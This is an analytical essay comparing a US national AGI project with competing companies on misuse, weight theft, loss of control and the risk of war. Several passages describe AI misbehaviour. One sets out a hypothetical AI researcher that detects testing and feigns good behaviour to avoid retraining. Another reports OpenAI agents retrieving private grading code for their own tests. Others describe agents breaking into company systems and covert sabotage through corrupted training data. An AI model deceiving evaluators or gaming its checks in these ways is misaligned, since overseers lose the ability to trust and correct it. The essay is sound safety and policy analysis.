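The best open-weight models are Chinese, and people use them all over the world. In August 2026, they made up seven of the ten most-used models on the AI marketplace OpenRouter, according to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. A US national project or an ordinary law could stop American companies from publishing their weights, but attackers could still download a Chinese model. In July, US officials reportedly considered banning American businesses from using Chinese models, but a ban would not help much either. Amodei pointed out in a statement for Anthropic that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

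Decisions in China therefore matter more here than who runs American AI. Some Chinese developers and officials have become more cautious. In October Moonshot removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The Chinese government had just proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that find security flaws. But Moonshot's stated aim is only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A company could meet that aim and still publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed model of six months earlier.

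### Theft

Barnett and Scher expect AI companies to build very advanced systems before they can protect them from a foreign intelligence service, and expect America's adversaries to steal the systems if that happens.

Several incidents in 2026 show weaknesses in the companies' security. In October the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its scheme for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

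That same month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested*. In July, five of OpenAI's own AI agents ran commands on its research computers and retrieved private code for grading their tests, according to the company's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*.

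Nobody is known to have stolen a frontier model in any of these incidents, though a victim might never notice a skilful theft or might keep quiet about it. A company can guard its weights much more strictly than its payroll, but a start-up has far fewer resources than a spy agency. Anthropic evidently wants better protection for its weights, which was one reason for its six-week training delay.

Theft matters even when a company has good safeguards against misuse, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without those safeguards. The measures described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) therefore combine stricter limits on dangerous uses with stronger protection of the weights.

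Research secrets are harder to protect than model weights. The weights of a large model are an enormous file, so a company can watch for unusually large transfers. But an employee can remember a method that makes training much cheaper and openly take it to a competitor.

### One large target or several smaller ones

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives arguments on both sides of whether a merged project would be harder to steal from. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could change society.

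Merging the companies into a national project would leave fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. The project would also have more money for security than any single company and would probably get the government's best protection. But a project that openly aimed at supremacy would be a more tempting target, and foreign spies might try harder and start earlier, before the defences were ready. A project much bigger than all the companies put together could also be easier to get into, because every extra employee or building gives a thief another opportunity.

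Suppose, using invented figures, that five companies have equally dangerous models and each has a 5 percent chance per year of losing its weights to thieves. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its weights in a given year is about 23 percent. A single project would be safer as long as its own yearly risk stayed below 23 percent, even if that risk were more than four times that of any one company.

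If the government helped the companies without merging them and halved each one's risk of theft, their combined risk would fall from 23 percent to about 12, and the project would be safer only if its risk were lower than that. The thefts also may not be independent, because a spy agency that can rob one company can probably rob the others. In that case, five companies are not much riskier than one.

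Forethought considers it plausible that the US government would provide or require strong security at several companies, since it does not want China to have their model weights. Forethought concludes that a merger is more likely to keep models away from criminals and terrorists than from China. Better security would prevent weaker groups from stealing the models, but China has the skill to keep trying and would have more reason to after a merger.

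State projects have lost important secrets before. The Manhattan Project had armed guards, mail censorship and secret sites, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A month later, other attackers used one of them in WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted hospitals across Britain. Companies might well have done no better against the same spies and thieves, but these cases give reason to doubt that a government could keep the weights of its best model secret for long.

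### Paid access and Anthropic's release pause

Most people use frontier AI through a service, so the developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Many developers also use misuse classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Amodei argues in his November essay that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on these safeguards and on how well the developer tests them.

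In the same essay he disclosed that Anthropic's own safeguards were not good enough. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause delayed some launches and will last until the classifiers improve. It is separate from the training delay and probably affects misuse more directly, because it keeps outsiders from using the new models.

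This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up sales to prevent misuse. But Anthropic sets its own standard and decides when it has met it, and its rivals are free to keep releasing models. An attacker needs only one sufficiently capable model with weak safeguards, so the least careful company in a race largely determines the risk.

A national project could apply one standard for safeguards to every American frontier model, or offer the public no access at all. A single standard would stop attackers from seeking out the model with the weakest safeguards, although a flaw in the shared safeguards would affect every model at once. A mandatory standard for private companies would have much the same effect. Denying public access would prevent misuse by customers, but it would also remove the economic benefits of access and the check that wide access places on the government's power.

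It would also make defenders' work harder. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the platform's staff first tried to investigate with commercial American models. Safety restrictions kept those models from analysing some of the malicious code, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead, as Hall reports. Safeguards cannot easily distinguish an attacker from a victim who needs to study the attack. Verified access for security teams would help, but someone has to decide who qualifies. Hanna Foerster, a researcher at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find special access much harder to get than those who work on defence.

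Paid access also helps foreign developers through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes much less computing power than starting from scratch. Amodei wrote in the July statement for Anthropic that industrial-scale distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, though not level with them. A national project that sold no access would cut off this supply of answers. That may be the most useful thing it could do to limit open release, because it could slow Chinese developers whose decisions Washington does not control.

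### Can defenders stay ahead?

Supporters of defensive acceleration accept that dangerous capabilities will spread and try to get defences ready first. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularised the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). For example, an AI developer can let trusted defenders use its strongest model to find and repair software flaws before attackers have a comparable one.

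Software is a good test because defenders have now tried this on a large scale. Organisations that track software flaws had recorded more than 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

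Many of these flaws had existed for years, so finding them is progress if someone then repairs them, but repairs are often slow. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 that the company had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. That is a repair rate of about 4 percent. The rate will rise as maintainers work through the reports, but many are volunteers, and AI can find flaws much faster than they can check and repair them.

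Attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws. That share has hardly changed, so AI has not made the typical flaw more likely to be exploited. But if the number of recorded flaws has doubled, the number exploited has roughly doubled too. Defenders are not clearly winning, even though they have had the best models first. If open-weight models match the hacking ability of today's best models in four to seven months, any flaw still unrepaired by then will be much easier for attackers to find.

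Biological attacks are harder still to defend against, because a software update can't protect people from a new virus. Amodei fears that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while the defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. It was very fast by historical standards, but more than 1.5 million people had died worldwide before American regulators authorised the first vaccine. On biology, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in experiments. Making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill, so these results do not show that a beginner could do it.

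Supporters of defensive acceleration can reply that there are defences besides vaccines, such as cleaner indoor air and better masks, which work against many airborne diseases, including ones that nobody has identified yet. Barnett and Scher agree that some measures would help. They think monitoring orders for synthetic DNA, for example, could reduce some biological risks at little cost. Their doubt that defences can cover every kind of weapon still seems a justified objection to relying on defensive acceleration alone for safety, but the defences that do work are worth pursuing.

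A national project has no obvious advantage in building such defences. A government can pay for vaccines and air filters without owning AI companies, and Operation Warp Speed relied on contracts with private drug makers. An AI project under military control might leave some software flaws unrepaired to use them against other countries. The NSA kept the Windows flaw that WannaCry later exploited secret for years before warning Microsoft.

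### How low is the project's misuse risk?

Barnett and Scher rate the misuse risk of a national project as low, but also list the spread of dangerous capabilities to terrorists and rogue states among the ways the project could fail. The low rating therefore applies to a project that works as planned, keeps its own models secure and eventually uses its advantage to shut down competing projects abroad. Until that shutdown, people outside the United States can still publish powerful models.

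Suppose American developers build a model with a dangerous new capability in January, and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one in June. A national project with perfect security would keep the capability from attackers only until June. In a company race, attackers might get it earlier through theft or a badly guarded service. The project therefore delays attackers' access to each capability by at most five months.

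The gain could be larger if the end of distillation slowed Chinese developers down, or smaller if the project reached dangerous capabilities sooner by pooling the companies' computing power. Five months would be quite valuable to a company repairing its software, but would make little difference against a biological weapon if the defence takes years. Biological weapons are the kind of misuse that worries Barnett and Scher most.

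"Middling" would be a fairer rating than "low" until a project could stop open release abroad. The government could also improve the light-touch arrangement's rating without a takeover by requiring strong protection of weights and testing every highly capable model before release. Amodei supports mandatory tests for both open and closed models, but notes in the statement for Anthropic that they would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

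## Whether a government project would keep better control of its AI

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high under both arrangements, and it is the only risk they grade the same for both. Researchers would not learn how to align a superintelligence merely because the work moved from companies to the government. A national project could still be safer if it gave them more time to learn how, or if it could stop more easily when they failed.

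### Why both arrangements get the worst grade

Competing companies and a national project would both probably use AI systems to do AI research before they could verify those systems' goals. Anthropic and other companies have already begun, and Barnett and Scher expect a national project to do the same.

Suppose one of these AI researchers has a goal its developers did not intend, and can recognise when they are testing it. If it misbehaves during a test, they will retrain it, so behaving well serves its goal, whatever that goal is. The developers see good results and let it help design and test its successor. The successor is more capable and harder to understand, and part of the evidence for its safety comes from a misaligned system. The developers might not discover the problem until they can no longer correct it.

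Faster research would also be harder to oversee. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. A laboratory could have other AI systems review the research, but it would need to know that it could trust them.

Barnett and Scher list two ways a national project could fail at alignment. The problem may be too hard to solve in the time available, or it may be fairly easy but the project gets it wrong by rushing. Better management could prevent the second failure but not the first. Nobody knows which is more likely. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that the difficulty could range "from very easy to impossible".

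### How a merger could buy time

In the formal models, a developer with no rivals has less reason to cut safety. Merging the companies would also remove the danger that one reckless company causes a disaster even if the others are careful. A government project whose leaders were only average in caution might therefore be better than the race. But if the project's leaders turned out to be reckless, no careful American company would be left to build a safer system first.

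Pooling the companies' computing power could also lengthen the American lead. Forethought explains that faster progress now could allow slower progress later, because a project that is further ahead can pause for longer before China catches up. The best time to pause would be after AI reaches roughly human level but before it becomes superintelligent. Researchers would then have powerful systems to study, and those systems could help with the research.

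As an invented example, suppose that three American companies will reach that critical point about a month apart, the first in 24 months, and that a Chinese developer will reach it in 30. The leading company could pause for only a month before an American rival overtook it. A rule binding all three would allow a pause of six months. A merged project with three times the computing power would be less than three times as fast, because research also needs people and ideas, but it might get there in 18 months and could then pause for a year.

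| | First American arrival | Chinese arrival | Longest pause without losing the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | Month 24 | Month 30 | 1 month |
| Three companies under a common rule | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| One merged project | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| One merged project, with bureaucratic delays and a faster China | Month 21 | Month 27 | 6 months |

The merger gains 11 months over the race. Five of these come from ending competition between American companies, which a common rule would also do. The other six come from pooling computers, which means the project reaches the critical point six months sooner but doesn't change when China arrives. That is still a gain if safety research is more productive with powerful models to work on.

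The last row shows what would happen if the project lost three months to bureaucracy and China sped up by three months in response. The merger would then allow a pause no longer than the one under the common rule.

The value of the pause depends on how hard alignment is. If the remaining safety work takes three months, the common rule is enough without the merger. If it takes nine months, only the merged project has time, and only if all goes well. If it takes ten years, the merged project fails too. Barnett and Scher think the work may take decades, which explains why they give both arrangements the same grade. Someone who expects it to take about a year should see a much bigger difference between them.

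A single authority could also redirect the work instead of stopping it. Barnett and Scher suggest that a project might aim at one specific strategic capability, which could require AI that is less intelligent, and therefore less dangerous, than superintelligence. It might also use AI workers of roughly human ability to build an economic lead without making them more capable, or assign its staff to develop the technology needed to enforce an international halt. If a company chose one of these courses alone, its rivals would continue towards superintelligence.

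### Why the project might not use its lead

A project founded to beat China would be hard to pause. Forethought warns that this could be true even if the merger lengthened the American lead, because political support for the project would depend on presenting it as a race. To pause, a president who had spent perhaps $150 billion a year on winning would have to tell voters that the country was stopping while ahead because of a danger many of them could not see.

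AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* calls this kind of project a "Manhattan Trap" and lists a higher risk of losing control as one of its three dangers. The case for racing rests on the belief that superintelligence would be powerful enough to give one country a decisive advantage, but a system that powerful could also do enormous damage if it were misaligned.

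Military urgency can also lead officials to accept greater risks. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the push for military AI, which supporters call necessary for national security, weakens risk thresholds and leaves life-or-death decisions to technologists instead of legislators. It adds that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones, so low standards in a government project might spread to civilian AI.

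How well a government project controlled its AI would depend a lot on which government was in charge. Basu summed up the White House's terms for the companies in September 2026 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A project run by the same officials might well start with the same approach, although a later administration could be more careful.

Secrecy would make a government project's mistakes harder to catch. METR was able to publish an unflattering review of Anthropic's risk report because the company allowed it. A classified project could give security clearances to outside evaluators, but other scientists could not check their conclusions, and the public might never hear of them.

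*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes an open, civilian programme modelled on Apollo, which would invest heavily in safety and security research and try to earn public trust. Such a programme would preserve more outside criticism than a secret project but protect research from theft less well. However, none of its seven objectives is a way to stop the work, and several are meant to spread AI through the economy faster.

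Teams inside the project might also race each other, as Forethought points out. American nuclear weapons research is a precedent. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly because the physicist Edward Teller and his supporters thought Los Alamos was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The two laboratories competed for warhead designs for decades, although the same government paid for both. Rival teams can find each other's errors, but an AI project that copied this arrangement would keep some of the pressure to race that a merger is supposed to remove.

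Forethought's best guess is that a merger would not significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. It expects racing between the United States and China to intensify, and thinks regulation could control much of the racing between companies. Someone who doubts that Congress will ever pass strong regulation has more reason to favour a merger. But Congress would probably have to approve a merger too, and it is hard to see why that would be easier than passing regulation.

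### Designing a project that could stop

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, and asks how to make such a project safer if it does. The paper announces four priorities but sets out only three:

- Keep assessing how hard alignment is. If fixes for deception stop working as models grow, for example, that is a sign that it is hard.
- Keep the option of giving up the race.
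- Plan from the start for what happens after AGI, including how to use an advantage without violence or provoking retaliation.

The paper then proposes seven safety features. Five would work in private companies if Congress required them, and the government could carry out the other two itself without taking over any company.

| Feature | What it involves | Could companies have to adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
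| Information escalation | Staff report dangerous capabilities quickly and can object without revealing their names | Yes |
| Pause protocols | Staff can stop a training run, and work resumes only after a safety review | Yes |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts approve or refuse major steps, with legal authority from Congress | Yes, with a regulator in the board's place |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practices and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Yes |
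| Geopolitics division | Officials track rival countries' progress and plan for crises | No, but it needs no merger |
| Verification project | Researchers develop ways to check that countries obey an AI treaty | No, but it needs no merger |
| Automated research plan | The project limits how far AI may speed up research and what authority it may have | Yes |

The project's leaders would receive reports at regular intervals, after every large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed any of a list of abilities. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the system that US agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

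Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, as a worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to halt production. The request would go to one designated person, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Extending the stop would need approval from increasingly senior people, to prevent sabotage. The president could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis.

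Continuing would be much harder than stopping. The team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, before training a model, refining it, using it inside the project or giving it new powers. The board could approve it only by a supermajority. American nuclear regulators already require something similar of reactor designers, who must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

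Nobody can yet make a full safety case for an AI system much more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a project that followed these rules would therefore probably have to pause, and that the rules would in effect delay AGI. The design would make the project safer largely by slowing it down, so a government determined to win would be tempted to weaken the design. Putting the board's powers into law would make that harder.

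Hastings-Woodhouse thinks one important advantage of government control is that a project could set a single group of thresholds for pausing without worrying that a less careful company would get ahead. A law could set the same thresholds for every American company, but a merger would still make them easier to enforce, since the government would employ or direct the people doing the work instead of having to inspect them.

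The White House accord already includes weaker versions of some of these features, such as outside audits and board committees. The committees have no legal power to keep a company from training a model, but Congress could create a regulator with that power.

### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

In February 2025, Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The original project is useful evidence about whether a state programme stops when the reason for it disappears.

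Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. But Germany had decided against a crash programme in 1942, and by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found documents showing how little it had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned once it was clear that Hitler would not get the bomb, as William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, recounts in *Principles for the AGI Race*. Almost all of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb in July.

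Some of those who stayed tried to influence how the government would use the weapon. In July, the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 others signed a petition asking the president not to use it before Japan had refused publicly announced surrender terms. The project's military head held the petition back, and President Truman apparently never saw it. An opinion article on Common Dreams argues that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent. Four physicists advised the committee that considered the bomb's use, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding.

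The project continued partly because the United States was still at war with Japan, not just out of momentum. But the government had found a new use for a weapon it began building for another reason, and it could do the same with AI if the Chinese threat turned out to be smaller than expected. Governments have also kept racing because they misjudged their rivals. In the late 1950s the United States hurried to build long-range missiles for fear of a Soviet lead, and in 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the officials who assess China's progress separate from the people building AGI, because the builders might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster.

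Apollo is a more encouraging precedent. In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed three astronauts. NASA was racing the Soviet Union to the Moon and had a presidential deadline, but it flew no crews for over 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, and it still met the deadline. A state project can therefore stop in the middle of a race, at least after a visible accident that leaves time for repairs, but a misaligned superintelligence might not leave that time.

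Private developers may be no better than a government project at stopping. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) uses Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to examine why scientists kept building something they knew could wipe out humanity. Tallarita finds their reasons "eerily similar" to arguments that AI developers make today, and concludes that if superintelligence is possible, people will very probably build it for some of the same reasons. If so, the temptation to continue comes as much from the technology and the fear of rivals as from government control.

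Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and points out that a nuclear weapon does its damage directly, while an AI model may do harm later, when malicious people use it. But Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person too much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that may eventually harm millions. A national project could move that responsibility from several chief executives to one president. Hastings-Woodhouse's rules would avoid this by letting one person stop the work but requiring many to agree before it continues.

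Another difference, which matters more for loss of control, is that AI researchers have no theory for predicting what goals a new model will have, whereas physicists understood the main principles of fission before the Manhattan Project began and could calculate some of its dangers. Before the first test, for example, they worked out that the explosion was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere.

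The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that AI and nuclear technology both need finite physical inputs, which governments can try to control to help stop a project. For AI, these include advanced chips. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a data centre keeps no physical trace of whether its chips ran a permitted or a forbidden computation. Outsiders might therefore find it easier to confirm that a project had switched off its computers than that it had switched to safer work.

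### State-run and private nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry allows a more direct comparison of government and private control. The federal government owns the plants that make nuclear weapons, while private companies own most of the reactors that generate electricity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules for the power reactors and must license them before they operate. At the weapons sites, an independent safety board gives advice. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the Energy Department has to respond to this advice but can reject it.

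For four decades the nuclear weapons sites had no safety board. The officials responsible for production also judged its safety, and secrecy and the demand for warheads came first. Congress created the board only in 1988, a year before federal agents raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado. The contractor that ran the plant later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. The Hanford site in Washington state still holds more than 50 million gallons of radioactive waste, some of it in tanks that have leaked. Since 2001 the government has paid more than $20 billion in compensation and medical costs for weapons workers who became ill.

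Chessen and Martell put the number of deaths from American nuclear power at 11 in 70 years. The industry has had serious failures, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but regulators could order changes at every plant afterwards. Its record is not strictly comparable with that of the weapons plants, which did different and often dirtier work, much of it before scientists understood the long-term effects. Deaths and compensation for illness are also different measures of harm. Even so, the weapons sites show the danger of a government supervising its own urgent, secret programme.

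A government can run a dangerous technology safely. The US Navy has run reactors at sea since 1955 and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. One office controls the reactors' design and operation and the crews' training, and its director serves for eight years, which gives some protection from political pressure. A national AI project could copy that arrangement. But naval engineers can test a reactor's parts until they fail and calculate what will happen next. AI developers cannot yet do this for a model's goals, so an equally strict AI office would have to refuse permission much more often.

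## How rival states might respond

Even a well-run national project could lead to war if other countries feared its purpose. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high for a national project and moderate for the light-touch arrangement, mainly because they expect the Chinese government to see the two very differently.

### How the race looks from Beijing

Barnett and Scher expect that under the light-touch arrangement, China would see no open sign that the US government means to use AI to disempower it, so China would have less reason to race or sabotage American work. A national project would be more alarming, especially if its leaders called it a Manhattan Project for AI. Barnett and Scher suggest that Russia might threaten nuclear war to prevent an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. The United States and China might also go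 to war over fears of such an explosion.

This argument assumes that China can tell a corporate race from a national project, which became harder in 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's stated aim of "global AI dominance". The Pentagon has punished Anthropic for trying to restrict military uses of its models, and the director of national intelligence chairs the task force that deals with the companies. A foreign official could reasonably conclude that the United States is already seeking supremacy through its AI companies.

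In September, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, while House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent insisted on staying ahead of China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that Chinese experts thought both sides wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance in technology. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper.

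Disputes between companies have also become disputes between governments. When US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, China's foreign ministry asked the US to stop making unfounded accusations (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). Earlier, in August, the ministry condemned "camp-based confrontation" on AI in response to a report that Washington planned to stop members of its AI partnership from joining similar initiatives (Xinhua, *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI*, 2026).

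These statements suggest that private ownership reassures China less than Barnett and Scher assumed in 2025. However, the statements are public messaging, and none of them describes the companies as arms of the American state.

A declared US national project could still make things considerably worse, because China might begin to race in earnest if it believed that the United States was doing so. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that US-associated actors have constructed almost all of the story that it is. They also note that Washington has loosened its export controls enough to let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government trying to win a race for supremacy would be unlikely to allow those sales.

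### Would China sabotage a national project?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that China would want to stop a US national project to build superintelligence. Its example is a compound in the American desert, full of top researchers and of chips that the government has obtained under the Defense Production Act. If the project succeeded, the United States could dictate terms to China. If the project lost control of its AI, China would be in danger along with everyone else. China could use satellites to target the compound.

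It could start with mild measures and move to harsher ones:

- spying on the developers' messages, devices and buildings
- covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
- missile strikes on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI

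Covert sabotage has a precedent in Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might not realise it had been attacked. Moving the data centres underground would offer limited protection, because insiders and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would also make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

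*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that the great powers are already approaching a standoff, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No government will attempt an AI monopoly if it expects its rivals to disable the attempt.

Barnett and Scher discuss the same idea in their Threat of Sabotage scenario and are unsure it would be stable. For it to be stable, each country has to see what its rivals are building, be able to disrupt it, and have time to act before they finish. Each must also make clear which activities would provoke an attack, and its rivals must believe the threat. Security at the projects must be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to see inside and interfere.

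The two arrangements would probably meet these conditions to different degrees:

| What deterrence needs | Competing companies | National project |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can see the work | Fairly easy, since spies can exploit flaws in office software and phones | Harder if the project is secret, though satellites can spot a very large site |
| Rivals can disrupt it | Several targets with commercial security | Perhaps one main target with military security |
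| Rivals know what to attack | Difficult, because the same data centres may also serve customers | Easier if the project has its own sites |
| Rivals have enough warning | Not if the dangerous step needs few chips | Not if the dangerous step needs few chips |

A national project would give China a stronger motive for sabotage but might also be harder to sabotage. A company close to superintelligence would threaten China for the same reasons, however, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that large corporations are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects". Private ownership protects these companies from sabotage only as long as China doesn't believe they are about to succeed.

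Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the standoff safer by telling each other how they would respond to a dangerous project, building large data centres away from cities, and permitting inspections that distinguish such projects from ordinary AI services. They also suggest an agreement not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. A national project that followed this advice would deliberately leave itself open to attack, which its military supporters would find hard to accept.

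Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war over AI development that looked harmless, because both have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. These doubts have some historical support. In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme but decided against it, even though China did not yet have a bomb. Sabotage may also work only a few times, because the victim can repair the weakness exposed by each attack.

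Governments sometimes take enormous risks to prevent a rival from gaining an advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think governments would be most likely to take such risks if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its territory.

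AI could make war more likely even if no country attacks another's laboratories. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two countries could each overestimate their own strength and expect to win. Both dangers would exist under a corporate race or a national project, because companies can supply military AI just as a state project can. The difference between "middling" and "high" therefore seems reasonable for deliberate sabotage but too large for the overall risk of war.

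### Racing when both sides would rather wait

Two governments might race even if both expected to lose by it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan models this with two players, which can stand for the United States and China. Each decides when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I, and the AGI is worth V if it works as intended, which happens with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

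First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Other player: −(1 − π)D

Suppose, with invented figures, that deployment costs 10, the AGI works with probability 80 percent and a catastrophe costs each player 100.

| Value of AGI | First to deploy | Other player | Both together | If nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −22 | −20 | −42 | 0 |
| 30 | −6 | −20 | −26 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | −20 | −10 | 0 |
| 70 | 26 | −20 | 6 | 0 |

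When the AGI is worth 10, a player would rather let its rival deploy first. At 30, deploying first loses 6, but letting the rival deploy first loses 20, so each player rushes to deploy, even though both would do better if neither deployed. Tan calls the range where this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 12.5, where a player is indifferent between deploying first and letting its rival do so, to 37.5, where deploying first breaks even.

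If the loss from a catastrophe doubles to 200, the lower limit stays at 12.5, because both payoffs include that loss and it cancels out. The upper limit rises to 62.5. A more dangerous technology therefore widens the range in which countries race against their own interests. Tan concludes that a limited disaster would not slow the race merely by showing how dangerous AGI is.

Dearnaley's reason for not stopping alone, that a rival would be less safe, also applies in this model. If the United States puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and China's at 60, and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, it expects to lose 30 by deploying and 40 by letting China deploy. It would therefore rather go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

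The model's main weakness is that it leaves out the last column of the table, in which nobody deploys. Each player compares only going first with going second, because Tan assumes that the race is already under way and the rival will not stop. A player confident that its rival would hold back would wait, because it would prefer a payoff of zero to a loss of 6. Tan cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of countries' choices before a race begins. The study finds that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of moving first.

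The players in Tan's model are also identical and equally exposed to a catastrophe, and they cannot spend more to make their AI safer. The thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment, so they leave out what a player might learn by waiting another year. The model represents each country as one decision-maker, which fits a national project better than several competing companies.

The result depends on the payoffs. A threat of sabotage would punish only the player that went first. If the expected damage were 20, the race in the original example would begin at a value of 37.5 instead of 12.5. Sharing the AGI's value also helps. If the second player were sure to receive 40 percent of it, neither would deploy until the two together could expect to break even, at 62.5. A national project that sought a decisive strategic advantage would lead China to expect no such share, unless the project could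 credibly promise one.

### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons to cooperate. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and China understands this, then China has a reason to attack before the United States finishes building it. Even if the United States won the race, it could lose control of the system, and a system powerful enough to defeat China might let whoever commanded it overpower democratic institutions at home.

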